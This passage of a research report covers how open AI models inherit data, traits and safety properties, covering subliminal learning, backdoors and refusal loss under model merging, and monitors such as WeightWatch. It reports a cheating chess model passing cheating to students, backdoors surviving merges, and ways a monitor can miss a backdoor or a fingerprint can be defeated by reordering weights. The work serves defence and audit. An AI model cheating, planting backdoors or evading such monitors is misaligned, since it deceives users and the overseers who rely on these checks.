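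Adhikesaven and colleagues had no answer key to measure accuracy against. They tried to make one by hand, but many hours of work on a single model left them far from a complete graph. Instead, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the evidence for each of the 1,060 links and other candidates, search for corroboration and label each one verified, refuted or unclear. They counted only verified links. The best general-purpose system, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314. ModSleuth's lead came almost entirely from Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. On DR Tulu, ModSleuth found 44 links and GPT-5.5 Pro found 46.

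This test can't show how many dependencies ModSleuth missed. The system and its checker are both Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes, as Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge. Small error rates matter more in long chains. If each link had an independent 95% chance of being right, a chain of eight links would be entirely right only 66% of the time.

### A Claude model behind DR Tulu

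DR Tulu is a model for researching questions and writing long answers. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, its developers wrote in the main text of their paper that OpenAI models generated the training data. In an appendix, they also mentioned examples from Ai2 ScholarQA, a system that answers questions from scientific papers. ModSleuth followed that reference to ScholarQA's code, which uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, giving the chain Claude Sonnet 3.7 → ScholarQA → DR Tulu.

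The last piece of evidence is weaker than the rest because users can change a default. The code shows which model ScholarQA would normally call, but not which one wrote these examples. Logs from the original run would show that. Min is also one of DR Tulu's developers, so the ModSleuth team was well placed to ask, but it cites only the default setting.

### A Llama model behind SmolLM3

SmolLM3's card lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, among the model's pretraining data. Hugging Face chose those pages with a small classifier that scores how useful a page is for studying mathematics. According to Hugging Face's *FineMath classifier*, the classifier was trained on a million scores that a Llama model had given to sample pages. Llama's scores therefore indirectly influenced which pages SmolLM3 was trained on.

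Llama's scores only influenced which pages Hugging Face kept, so no Llama weights or Llama-written text reach SmolLM3 by this route. But the Llama 3 licence forbids using the model's "output or results" to improve any large language model except Llama 3 and its derivatives. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether scores used to train a filter fall under that clause.

It is unclear which Llama model gave the scores. The classifier's card links to Llama 3 70B Instruct, but the card for the dataset, Hugging Face's *FineMath*, names Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and the paper *SmolLM2* (2025) mentions only "the Llama3 model". The paper also gives a three-point scale, while the classifier's card gives scores from 0 to 5, so there may have been two rounds of scoring with different models. The version matters because the clause comes from the Llama 3 licence, and Llama 3.1 has a separate licence.

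### Why openness makes a model look more dependent

ModSleuth can find only what developers have disclosed, so its graph omits any unpublished filter or private dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore describe the graph as a lower bound. That is true only if its links are correct, since a false link that the checker misses would raise the count.

The more a developer publishes, the more dependencies ModSleuth can find. In the full graph of 9,112 links, 23.5% were supported only by evidence in training code or scripts. If the same developers had published their papers and model cards but not their code, ModSleuth would have missed those links and the models would have looked more self-sufficient. ModSleuth traced 409 upstream models and datasets for Olmo 3 Instruct. It would find none for a model whose developer published nothing, even if that developer had used just as many.

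Outsiders can also see precautions only when developers document them. Ai2 used part of the Llama-Nemotron dataset in Olmo 3, but kept only reasoning examples from DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no Llama model. If a developer had documented nothing, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had been equally careful or had used the whole dataset. Ranking models by their number of known dependencies would therefore penalise disclosure, as the leaderboard's flags did.

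### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another model (the teacher), which leaves no shared weights to compare. Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that reading the teacher's outputs is not enough to find out what the student learned.

Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning in 2025. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They remove any output that isn't a properly formatted list and fine-tune a student on the rest. They also fine-tune a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. When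 asked for its favourite animal, the student trained on the teacher's numbers often names the teacher's favourite.

In the original experiments, this worked only if teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. The idea is easiest to see when the teacher is a slightly changed copy of the student. Let δ be the teacher's task vector, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

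ηJᵀJδ.

The overlap between this change and δ is η|Jδ|², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so its step may not point the same way. The calculation assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, so it doesn't directly cover a teacher that only received an instruction.

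### Whether teacher and student must share a starting point

Some later work supports the view that teacher and student need the same starting model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then used its answers to unrelated questions to train two students. A student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although direct training raised Nemotron to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the task. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that a shared starting model is required, because a student needs nearly the same internal structure as its teacher to connect the odd patterns in the data with the trait.

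Tang and colleagues found exceptions in October 2026. They used Pythia, a family of small language models with versions meant to differ in their random starting weights or the order of their training data. The published versions that were supposed to have different starting weights actually had the same ones, so the researchers retrained two models. They then ran thousands of number-list experiments and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did.

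| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

When both starting weights and data order differed, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, though they made it much stronger in Pythia. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at ordinary language.

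The advantage of a shared start was less clear when students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities. In that set-up, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the list included probabilities for animal names, even though no animals appeared in the text. In a version limited to the teacher's most likely words, removing animal names eliminated almost all transfer from a 160-million-weight Pythia model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between those two models therefore came through the animal names rather than through unrelated data.

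### How fragile the effect is

The effect also varies between models when the teacher and student share a starting model. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B but found a weaker effect in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral AI's Ministral. Training on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for Donald Trump raised the student's rate of naming Trump from about 0.06% to 78%. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the controls to name those animals.

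Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the standard instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% when given no instruction. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Tang and colleagues later got transfer in a small Pythia model while training all of its weights, so adapters are not essential, but their result doesn't change the finding about prompts.

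More serious traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers with a backdoor that made them answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and gave students from the same base model only number lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat 58.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Both experiments used the teacher's next-word probabilities. When students were trained on ordinary generated lists instead, the backdoor needed fifty times as much data to transfer, and the rate of French answers never exceeded 17%. Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and don't estimate how often it happens in commercial training.

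A biased model may be able to pass on a trait without writing any training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) examines a method that takes an existing preference dataset, measures how much a hidden instruction increases a model's preference for the better answer in each pair, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. Training on these pairs strengthened the trait even in students based on different models. However, the method depends on choosing examples for this purpose, and Hugging Face chose FineMath's pages for their mathematics, so the result is not evidence that SmolLM3 picked up hidden traits from Llama.

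The conditions for stronger transfer may be fairly common among open models, because the most popular base models are also popular data generators. Adhikesaven and colleagues found 70 places where Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was used to generate, filter, transform or judge data. If a developer fine-tunes that checkpoint on text that the model generated, teacher and student share a starting point. The developer can't tell this from a dataset card that mentions only "synthetic data".

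## What happens to safety training and backdoors across merges

Merging passes on a parent model's behaviour directly through its weights, with no generated data in between. A user who cares about safety needs to know whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests, whether prompts that bypass the safety training of related models also work on it, and whether it has inherited a backdoor. The answers can differ, since a merged model might refuse every plainly worded harmful request and still respond to a backdoor's hidden trigger.

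### How refusals get lost

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests, and later training can change those weights again. Fine-tuning on coding exercises, for example, rewards the model only for matching the new answers, so if the exercises include no harmful requests, nothing penalises the model for forgetting how to refuse them. If every example shows a helpful answer, fine-tuning also repeatedly trains the model to answer rather than refuse.

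The damage to safety training varies widely. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Google chat model, Gemma-3-1B-IT, to grade medical prompts from 0 to 3 by how harmful they were. After this training, the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests disguised to get past safety training fell from 28.7% to 0.8%. The drop probably overstates the damage, because a model that replies to a harmful request with a grade hasn't refused it, even though it hasn't helped with it.

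Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, found that fine-tuning did almost no damage to safety training. They fine-tuned six chat models, including two sizes of Llama 2, on five ordinary datasets of instructions, code and mathematics. They used the same learning rate and batch size as Choudhary and colleagues, but went through the data once instead of three times. The fine-tuned models still complied with almost none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. It is hard to say which difference from Choudhary and colleagues' study mattered most, because these requests were worded plainly, the models were at least seven times larger and the training data was different.

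People also remove refusals on purpose, and a model's card may no longer show this after one more merge. For example, mergekit-slerp-hsnmwrx has an "abliterated" parent. If someone uses it in another merge, the new card will list it by name, but the word "abliterated" may not appear on the page. A user would have to open the parent's recipe to find it, or the grandparent's recipe after a further merge.

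### Merges with and without an unsafe parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that merging a misaligned model with safety-trained ones can make the result unsafe, because the merged model can inherit the misaligned model's harmful behaviour.

Zhe and colleagues later got a much more reassuring result with different parents. For each of their six chat models, they merged every pair of the five fine-tunes and sent the merges plain AdvBench requests. The Llama 2 merges complied with none of the requests. For the other four models, they report average compliance rates between 0.01 and 0.04 without a unit. These are probably percentages, since the main results table uses percentages and shows 0.0 for all six models.

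Both findings make sense once the parents' histories are written out. Let P be a pretrained model, s the change made by safety training, and a and b the changes made by two later fine-tunes. In the experiment by Zhe and colleagues, both parents started from the same safety-trained model, so their average is

0.5(P + s + a) + 0.5(P + s + b) = P + s + 0.5a + 0.5b.

All of s is still there. But if the second parent was fine-tuned directly from P and never had safety training, the average is

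0.5(P + s + a) + 0.5(P + b) = P + 0.5s + 0.5a + 0.5b.

Now only half of s is left. If someone altered a parent to remove refusals, even less of s remains, because that parent contributes a change that works against s. In all of these cases, a publisher could truthfully describe the merge as an even mix of two models from the same family.

The formula doesn't show how a model behaves with half of its safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) comes close to testing this by mixing instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic writing, got worse until they levelled off near the base model's score. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, barely moved, with Qwen's staying between 60% and 62%.

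The paper concludes that such a merge is inherently at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That doesn't quite follow, because base models are often poor at following instructions. A merge that kept the chat model's helpfulness but lost its refusals could be more useful to a malicious person than either parent. WMDP wouldn't detect this, because it measures a model's knowledge and not how readily it refuses.

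### Equal proportions, unequal influence

A merged model can be safe even when one of its parents is unsafe. Choudhary and colleagues trained a second copy of Gemma on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a dataset for training models to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged this copy in equal proportions with the grading model, which hardly ever refused.

| Model | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Harm grades correct |
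|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Grading model | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Refusing model | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Linear merge | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| SLERP merge | 81.2% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| TIES merge | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

The merges kept nearly all of the refusals but lost nearly all of the grading ability. They also inherited the refusing model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. Guessing among the four grades would be right about a quarter of the time, so the merges were probably refusing or answering in some other form instead of picking the wrong grade.

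The two fine-tunes' task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so the fine-tunes had not pushed the weights in opposite directions overall. But the refusing model's task vector was four to five times as long as the other's in every layer, and halving both leaves that ratio unchanged. Where the two models had changed a weight in opposite directions, the refusing model's direction prevailed in 73.5% of cases.

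The difference in length arose partly because the refusing model had about 29 times as much training data. Choudhary and colleagues therefore retrained it on only 9,000 examples, the same number as the grading model, after which it refused 77.0% of the disguised requests on its own. Linear and SLERP merges now refused 58.8% and the TIES merge 69.2%, but none of them graded more than 10.5% of prompts correctly. The DARE-TIES merge refused only 29.2% and graded 20.0% correctly. With the same two parents in the same proportions, the refusal rate therefore ranged from 29% to 69% depending on the merge method.

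The experiment used one pair of fine-tunes of one very small model. Choudhary and colleagues also point out that training the refusing model less both weakened it and shortened its task vector, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. If length is what matters, though, an unsafe parent with a long task vector could dominate a merge as the refusing model did here. A reader couldn't tell this from the recipe, which lists the proportions but not the lengths. Calculating the lengths requires the weights of the parents and their base.

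### Weaknesses shared by relatives

A model that refuses every plainly worded harmful request may still give in to someone who is trying to manipulate it. Zhe and colleagues found that the inherited weaknesses Ogawa and colleagues describe in fine-tunes also appear in merges. Merged models from a common base shared these weaknesses even if every parent refused harmful requests when tested alone. Merges from different bases had much less in common.

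Zhe and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to pretraining, arguing that safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. Their experiments can't settle this, because the models they call pretrained were chat models that had already been through safety training. The merges might share a flaw from pretraining or a gap in the safety training. Comparing merges whose parents had the same pretraining but separate safety training would help to distinguish these explanations.

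A merge's ancestry can matter for safety even if its immediate parents look fine. When researchers report a weakness in one Llama 2 chat model, people who run merges descended from it have reason to test those merges too, but they can only do so if they know about the connection.

### Why averaging weakens some backdoors and not others

A backdoor is a change to the weights, so averaging a backdoored model with clean ones shrinks it like any other change. Whether the backdoor still works depends on how much stronger it was than it needed to be. Suppose a trigger adds 10 points to the score of the attacker's chosen answer, which the right answer normally beats by 3. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the model's share of the merge, a half share still adds 5 points, and the model gives the attacker's answer. A quarter share adds only 2.5, so the model answers correctly. Real networks don't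 respond this evenly, but the example shows why a backdoor can seem unaffected by one merge and stop working after the next.

Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed averaging as a free way to clean backdoored models. Experiments on image generators partly support this. In *DiffSafeMerge*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) merged two generators in equal proportions in fourteen set-ups, with one or both parents backdoored. Plain merging removed the backdoor completely in ten set-ups. The trigger still worked 0.2% of the time in one, and between 48% and 100% of the time in the other three, which all used a type of backdoor designed to survive merging.

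Giving a backdoored model a smaller share of the merge doesn't guarantee safety, however. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers trained for different tasks, two of which had backdoors. On those two tasks, the triggers worked an average of 99.2% of the time in the original models and 93.1% after plain averaging, although each backdoored model had only a one-sixth share. On one of the two, classifying land use in satellite images (EuroSAT), the trigger still worked every time. When the models were merged with TIES instead, the average was 99.4%, perhaps because TIES keeps the largest changes and those included the backdoor.

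A trigger can also mislead a clean classifier. With clean models for the same two tasks, triggered images produced the attacker's answer 33.2% of the time, so the backdoors' own effect was smaller than the raw percentages suggest, but still large.

The backdoors also seemed to spread to tasks whose own models were clean. The clean model for SVHN, a test of reading house numbers, gave the attacker's answer on 36.2% of triggered images by itself and on 73.2% after averaging. Yang and colleagues think the backdoors sat partly in weights that all the tasks use. Some of the increase may reflect a worse classifier, because averaging also cut the model's ordinary accuracy on SVHN from 96.3% to 66.0%.

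Attackers can also make some hidden behaviour appear only after merging. In *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore urge developers to audit the merged model even if every parent model has passed an audit.

### Safety-aware merging and what it costs

Most merging methods choose the proportions of the parent models to improve test scores. Safety-aware methods also aim to keep the merged model safe. Hammoud and colleagues, for example, used synthetic safety data to help set the proportions, so that a risky parent counts for less.

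Another approach adds safety training back in. The method in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) combines the task vector of a Llama 3 model specialised in medicine or finance with that of a safety-trained model. This made the specialists substantially safer, with little or no loss on tests of their own subjects. In the earlier formula, it restores some of the s that a specialist lacks. Song and Zheng describe a more selective version that merges in a safety-trained model only at certain layers.

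Merging models to bring them closer to human preferences can degrade the quality of their text even when overall performance seems to improve. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* reports this problem in a study of sixteen models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, merged by task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. Song and Zheng consider it an open problem to merge medical models without weakening their safeguards, among which they include factual accuracy and appropriate uncertainty.

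Backdoors are harder to deal with because the person merging the models usually doesn't know which parent is compromised or what the trigger is. Yang and colleagues' method, Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), looks for weights that react strongly when it disturbs the input images, assuming that a backdoor makes a model unusually sensitive. It then resets those weights to their values in the pretrained model. DAM needs no labels or information about the trigger, but it does need sample images for every task.

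DAM reduced the triggers' average success rate on the two affected tasks to 64.5%, against 70.8% for the most accurate ordinary merging method tested. DAM's average accuracy across all six tasks was 85.2%, less than a point below that method's 85.9%. The triggers' success rate differed widely between the two tasks. On RESISC45, another set of satellite and aerial images, it fell to 43.4%, about the same as for a clean model. On EuroSAT it was still 85.6%, compared with 24.4% for a clean model. An older method, Fisher merging, had a lower average success rate for the triggers on the two tasks, at 59.6%, but its average accuracy across the six was only 76.3%.

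DAM did better with more clean models. After Yang and colleagues added a clean model for each affected task, the triggers worked 24.5% of the time with DAM and 29.5% with a simpler defence based on averaging, compared with an average of 24.8% for six clean models. This is encouraging for popular tasks, where someone merging models can find several independent fine-tunes, but offers little help with a speciality that only one publisher covers.

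DiffSafeMerge, a defence that Zhang and colleagues built for image generators, removes one parent's contribution to one part of the network at a time and measures how the output changes under several kinds of artificial noise. If the change is large and consistent across merging ratios, the method shrinks that contribution towards the base model. It then measures the error on clean images and reduces the shrinkage if that error has risen by more than 2%.

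With this defence, none of the backdoors worked in any of the fourteen set-ups. Zhang and colleagues generated 3,072 triggered images for each condition on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday pictures, and 768 on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, so the true success rates could still be as high as about 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively. The result is also a little weaker than it looks, because they tuned the method's settings on two of the set-ups, and at least one of these was among the three where plain merging had clearly failed.

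The loss of image quality was uneven. Zhang and colleagues measured it by FID, the statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Scores stayed between 46 and 57 on CIFAR-10 but averaged 164 on CelebA-HQ, where one case reached 340.

DAM and DiffSafeMerge both need the base model's weights, because they move suspicious weights back towards those of the base. DiffSafeMerge also assumes that whoever merges the models has a copy of the base that no attacker could have altered. Someone with only two merges of unclear history can't use either method as designed until they work out what the models were built on.

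### Detecting a backdoor with the base model's weights

The base model can also help to expose a backdoor after release. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, developed a monitor called WeightWatch that begins by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tune's. For each grid of weights it examines, it breaks the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

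Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output, and σ is the size of that change. The directions are ordered from largest change to smallest, and the monitor keeps the first twenty from each of two grids per layer. While the model runs, the monitor measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction. The normal range is set from ordinary conversations, and the monitor flags anything outside it. If a fine-tune contains a backdoor, one of the main directions is likely to correspond to it, and the trigger produces an unusual reading in that direction.

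Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored language model. For eight of them, it flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts containing the trigger and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. For the ninth, it caught only two-thirds. They attribute this to trigger words that also appeared in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range, and the monitor did much better in a repeat test with different trigger words.

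They also tried analysing the fine-tuned weights alone, without the subtraction, on five models that had picked up a backdoor from poisoned human feedback.

| Backdoored model | Triggered prompts flagged with the base | Triggered prompts flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% |

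The monitor's false alarm rate was below 2% with the base model and about 10% without it. Without the base model, the monitor flagged ordinary inputs more often than triggered prompts on trojan1 and trojan4. It worked perfectly on two other models, but a user wouldn't know in advance which kind they had.

It also matters which ancestor the reviewer subtracts. Suppose an attacker adds a backdoor k to a base model B, and somebody else innocently fine-tunes the result by f. If the reviewer subtracts the immediate parent, the backdoor cancels out:

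(B + k + f) − (B + k) = f.

Subtracting B gives k + f, which still contains the backdoor. A reviewer who correctly identifies the parent but goes no further back could therefore subtract out the backdoor they were looking for. The same thing happens if a model card lists a compromised model as the base and omits its ancestors.

The published tests covered only fine-tunes. In a merge, subtracting the common base leaves a mixture of the scaled changes from every parent, and a harmless parent with a long task vector might account for most of the leading directions. A backdoor that makes up a small share of the combined change could then fall outside the first twenty directions and still work.

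WeightWatch also can't certify that a model is clean before anyone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan searched ordinary conversations for signs of unusual behaviour, but they note that this can reveal a backdoor only if some of the conversations contain the trigger. WeightWatch is better suited to catching the trigger when someone first tries it.

### What a parent's safety tests can predict

In the main experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, averaging the parents' test results in the proportions of the merge poorly predicted the merged models' performance on two safety skills. The average predicted that the merges would refuse about 44% of disguised harmful requests, but they refused 81% to 85%. It also predicted that they would grade 39% of prompts correctly, but the best merge graded only 12.9% correctly.

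In the experiment by Zhe and colleagues, the parents' results were a much better guide to how the merges behaved. Every parent refused nearly all plain harmful requests, and so did every merge. The parents had all inherited their safety training from the same checkpoint and had changed little since. A user who can confirm both conditions for a merge's parents has some reason to expect that the merge will still refuse such requests. A model card with only the description "based on Llama 2" isn't enough to confirm either condition, because Llama 2 comes in both pretrained and chat versions.

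A bad result for a parent shows the user which fault to look for in the merge. If the parent complied with a certain kind of harmful request, the user can send the same requests to the merge and compare the answers. This takes far less work than designing a new evaluation, and it works best if whoever tested the parent published the prompts and identified the exact checkpoint. The user should also include harmless requests, since a merge that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

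Good test results from the parent models are weaker evidence when it comes to backdoors, because the evaluators probably never used the trigger and merging can bring out behaviour that no parent showed on its own.

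## Testing whether two models share ancestry

Before reviewers rely on a parent model's safety tests or subtract its weights, they need to know that it is the parent. If the model card names no parent, or names one they doubt, they can pick a candidate and test whether the model under review reuses its weights. A checksum can confirm an exact copy, but Thakur and Khoury (2026) point out in *Training Leaves Traces* that it stops matching after any change to the weights. For all other cases, reviewers need a measure of partial similarity.

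### Signals in weights and activations

The simplest measure treats each model as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(X, Y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (|X| |Y|).

|X| is the length of the list, the square root of the sum of its squares. Suppose X has only four weights, (3, −1, 2, −2), and fine-tuning turns them into (3.1, −0.9, 2, −2.2). The cosine is 18.6/18.62, or 0.999. For an unrelated list, (1, 3, −2, −2), the cosine with X is 0.

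Real models can give results almost as clear. Bin Adil and Aamir compared the quantized copy of Mistral-7B with the original and got 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool reads only about half a million weights from each type of grid, at the same positions in every model.

Cosine similarity stays high after quantization and ordinary fine-tuning, but it depends on the order of the weights. Reordering the four fine-tuned weights as (2, 3.1, −2.2, −0.9) lowers the cosine with X to 0.02. In a real network, someone can reorder the units in a layer without changing the output. When Thakur and Khoury did this to tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the cosine with the base model fell by 0.93 to 0.99.

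In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) use a measure that ignores where individual weights are positioned. Each layer has four grids of attention weights, called query, key, value and output. The researchers calculate each grid's standard deviation, which is how widely its weights spread around their average. This gives each model four curves running from the first layer to the last. They rescale each curve to remove differences in overall size, then correlate it with the matching curve from the other model.

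According to Bin Adil and Aamir, these curves survive fine-tuning and continued pretraining. They also write that reordering defeats the measure, but reordering the numbers in a grid can't change their standard deviation. Rescaling some layers more than others would change the curve. The main weakness is that each curve has only one number per layer, so two models might have similar curves without sharing any weights.

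A third signal comes from breaking each grid into separate directions, as WeightWatch does with the difference between two models. Reordering or rotating the grid doesn't change the sizes of these directions, called singular values, but rescaling does. Thakur and Khoury tested this signal using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Singular values scored 0 on rescaled networks, meaning every unrelated pair scored higher than every related one. Even on unaltered small language models, they scored only 0.73.

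Reviewers can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal activity. The method in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) records three numbers per layer for each input. It matches layers by relative depth, so it can compare models with different numbers of layers. It then averages the cosine similarities between the two models and checks the result against a threshold. Reordering units matters less here because it doesn't change what the network computes. But reviewers need suitable inputs and the hardware to run both models, and similar activity may come from similar training instead of shared weights. Results also depend on the measure used. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, one standard measure of activation similarity scored 0.99 or better and another scored 0.83 to 0.86.

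If the suspect model is available only through an online service, outsiders have to work from its outputs. A test by Nikolic and others (2025) checks whether two models predict the same next words more often than unrelated control models do. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones. The reported precision of 99.32% and recall of 91.25% imply that the test identified 146 of the related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair.

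### The centred residual signature

Thakur and Khoury designed their own measure, published in August 2026, to withstand both reordering and rescaling. It applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the signal passing through instead of replacing it. In the simplest case, a block first multiplies the signal by one grid of weights, W_in, and later by another, W_out. The measure uses the product of the two:

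M = W_out W_in.

If someone reorders the hidden units between the weight matrices W_in and W_out, the matrices become PW_in and W_outPᵀ, where P is the matrix that does the reordering. The product M = W_outW_in stays the same because PᵀP is the identity. Doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves M unchanged.

Comparing M directly can mislead, because training makes M's diagonal entries build up together in any residual network, usually in the negative direction. Thakur and Khoury suggest, without claiming proof, that this happens because training adjusts both grids of a block in tandem. The pattern did not appear when they trained a network without the connections that carry the signal past each block. A test based on this pattern alone had an AUROC of 0.417, which is worse than guessing, because unrelated models have it too.

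The method therefore subtracts the average diagonal value from every diagonal entry:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I.

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is its number of rows, and I is a grid with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder is specific to one training history. The method compares these remainders by cosine similarity, finds the best match between the two models' blocks, and averages the matched scores. An average near 1 means shared ancestry, and one near 0 means none.

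Centring reduced the average similarity between independently trained small language models from 0.027 to 0.0015. Centring wasn't strictly necessary in that test, because the uncentred similarity also separated every related pair from every unrelated one.

| Models tested | Original models | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Lowest related score | Highest unrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
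| Small residual networks | 3 | 75 | 84 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2-style models, about 30 million weights | 3 | 21 | 24 | 0.855 | 0.004 |
| Public models compared with Llama 2 7B | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.336 | 0.0004 |

The measure also separated all 52 pairs in another test on small networks. In the Llama test, the chat version and Vicuna scored above 0.99, while CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. All seven unrelated models scored far lower than CodeLlama, below 0.00005 according to Thakur and Khoury's text, although their table lists 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA.

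Many of the pairs share the same original model, so these results cover fewer independent cases than there are pairs. Ordinary cosine similarity also got a perfect AUROC on the unaltered networks, so the new measure's advantage is in cases where someone has reordered or rescaled the weights. The new measure only works on models with the same number of layers and width.

### From kinship to direction

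These scores don't depend on the order in which the two models are compared, so a high score is equally consistent with X being Y's parent, Y being X's parent, or both being fine-tunes of a third model. Release dates may help, but a developer can publish an old checkpoint after its descendants.

MoTHer, which Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen published in 2025, is designed to recover a whole family tree of models. It links models whose weights are close together. To infer which of two linked models came first, it uses kurtosis, a measure of how many weights lie far from the average, assuming that this changes steadily in one direction during training. It then finds the tree that best fits both kinds of evidence overall. Ogawa and colleagues recovered every link in their 25 test trees, ignoring direction, using only the distances between weights. At least in families built under controlled conditions,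 it is much easier to work out which models are related than which came first.

Li and colleagues determine which of two models is the parent by using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Suppose a parent P has two weights, both 0, and two fine-tunes, A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1). The changes from P to A and from P to B are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The changes from A to P and from A to B are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and their cosine is 0.71 because both include the step back to P. With B as the witness, the method compares these two cosines and picks P, the model with the lower one, as the parent.

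This method works as long as separate fine-tunes move the weights in different directions. If the weight changes that produced A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.1, the method gets the direction of descent wrong when A's change is less than a fifth as long as B's. It can therefore fail when A is a very light fine-tune and the witness, B, is a heavy one.

On 176 language models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. It was less reliable at telling parent–child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Each family consisted of one base model and its descendants, so the main test mostly required recognising the original, which is easier than ordering two later models. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from Hub metadata and model descriptions, so some models labelled as parents may be grandparents. In a separate test, they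 recovered the order of all five chains of successive fine-tunes.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, compare changes in weights with changes in what the models know. Their January method needs P₀, the parent's weights before its own training. From these it builds an extra model that represents what fine-tuning took away:

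E = P₀ + P − C,

where P is the parent and C is the suspected child. It then runs all three models on sample inputs and converts the responses into vectors. If C descends from P, the vector for P should match the sum of those for C and E.

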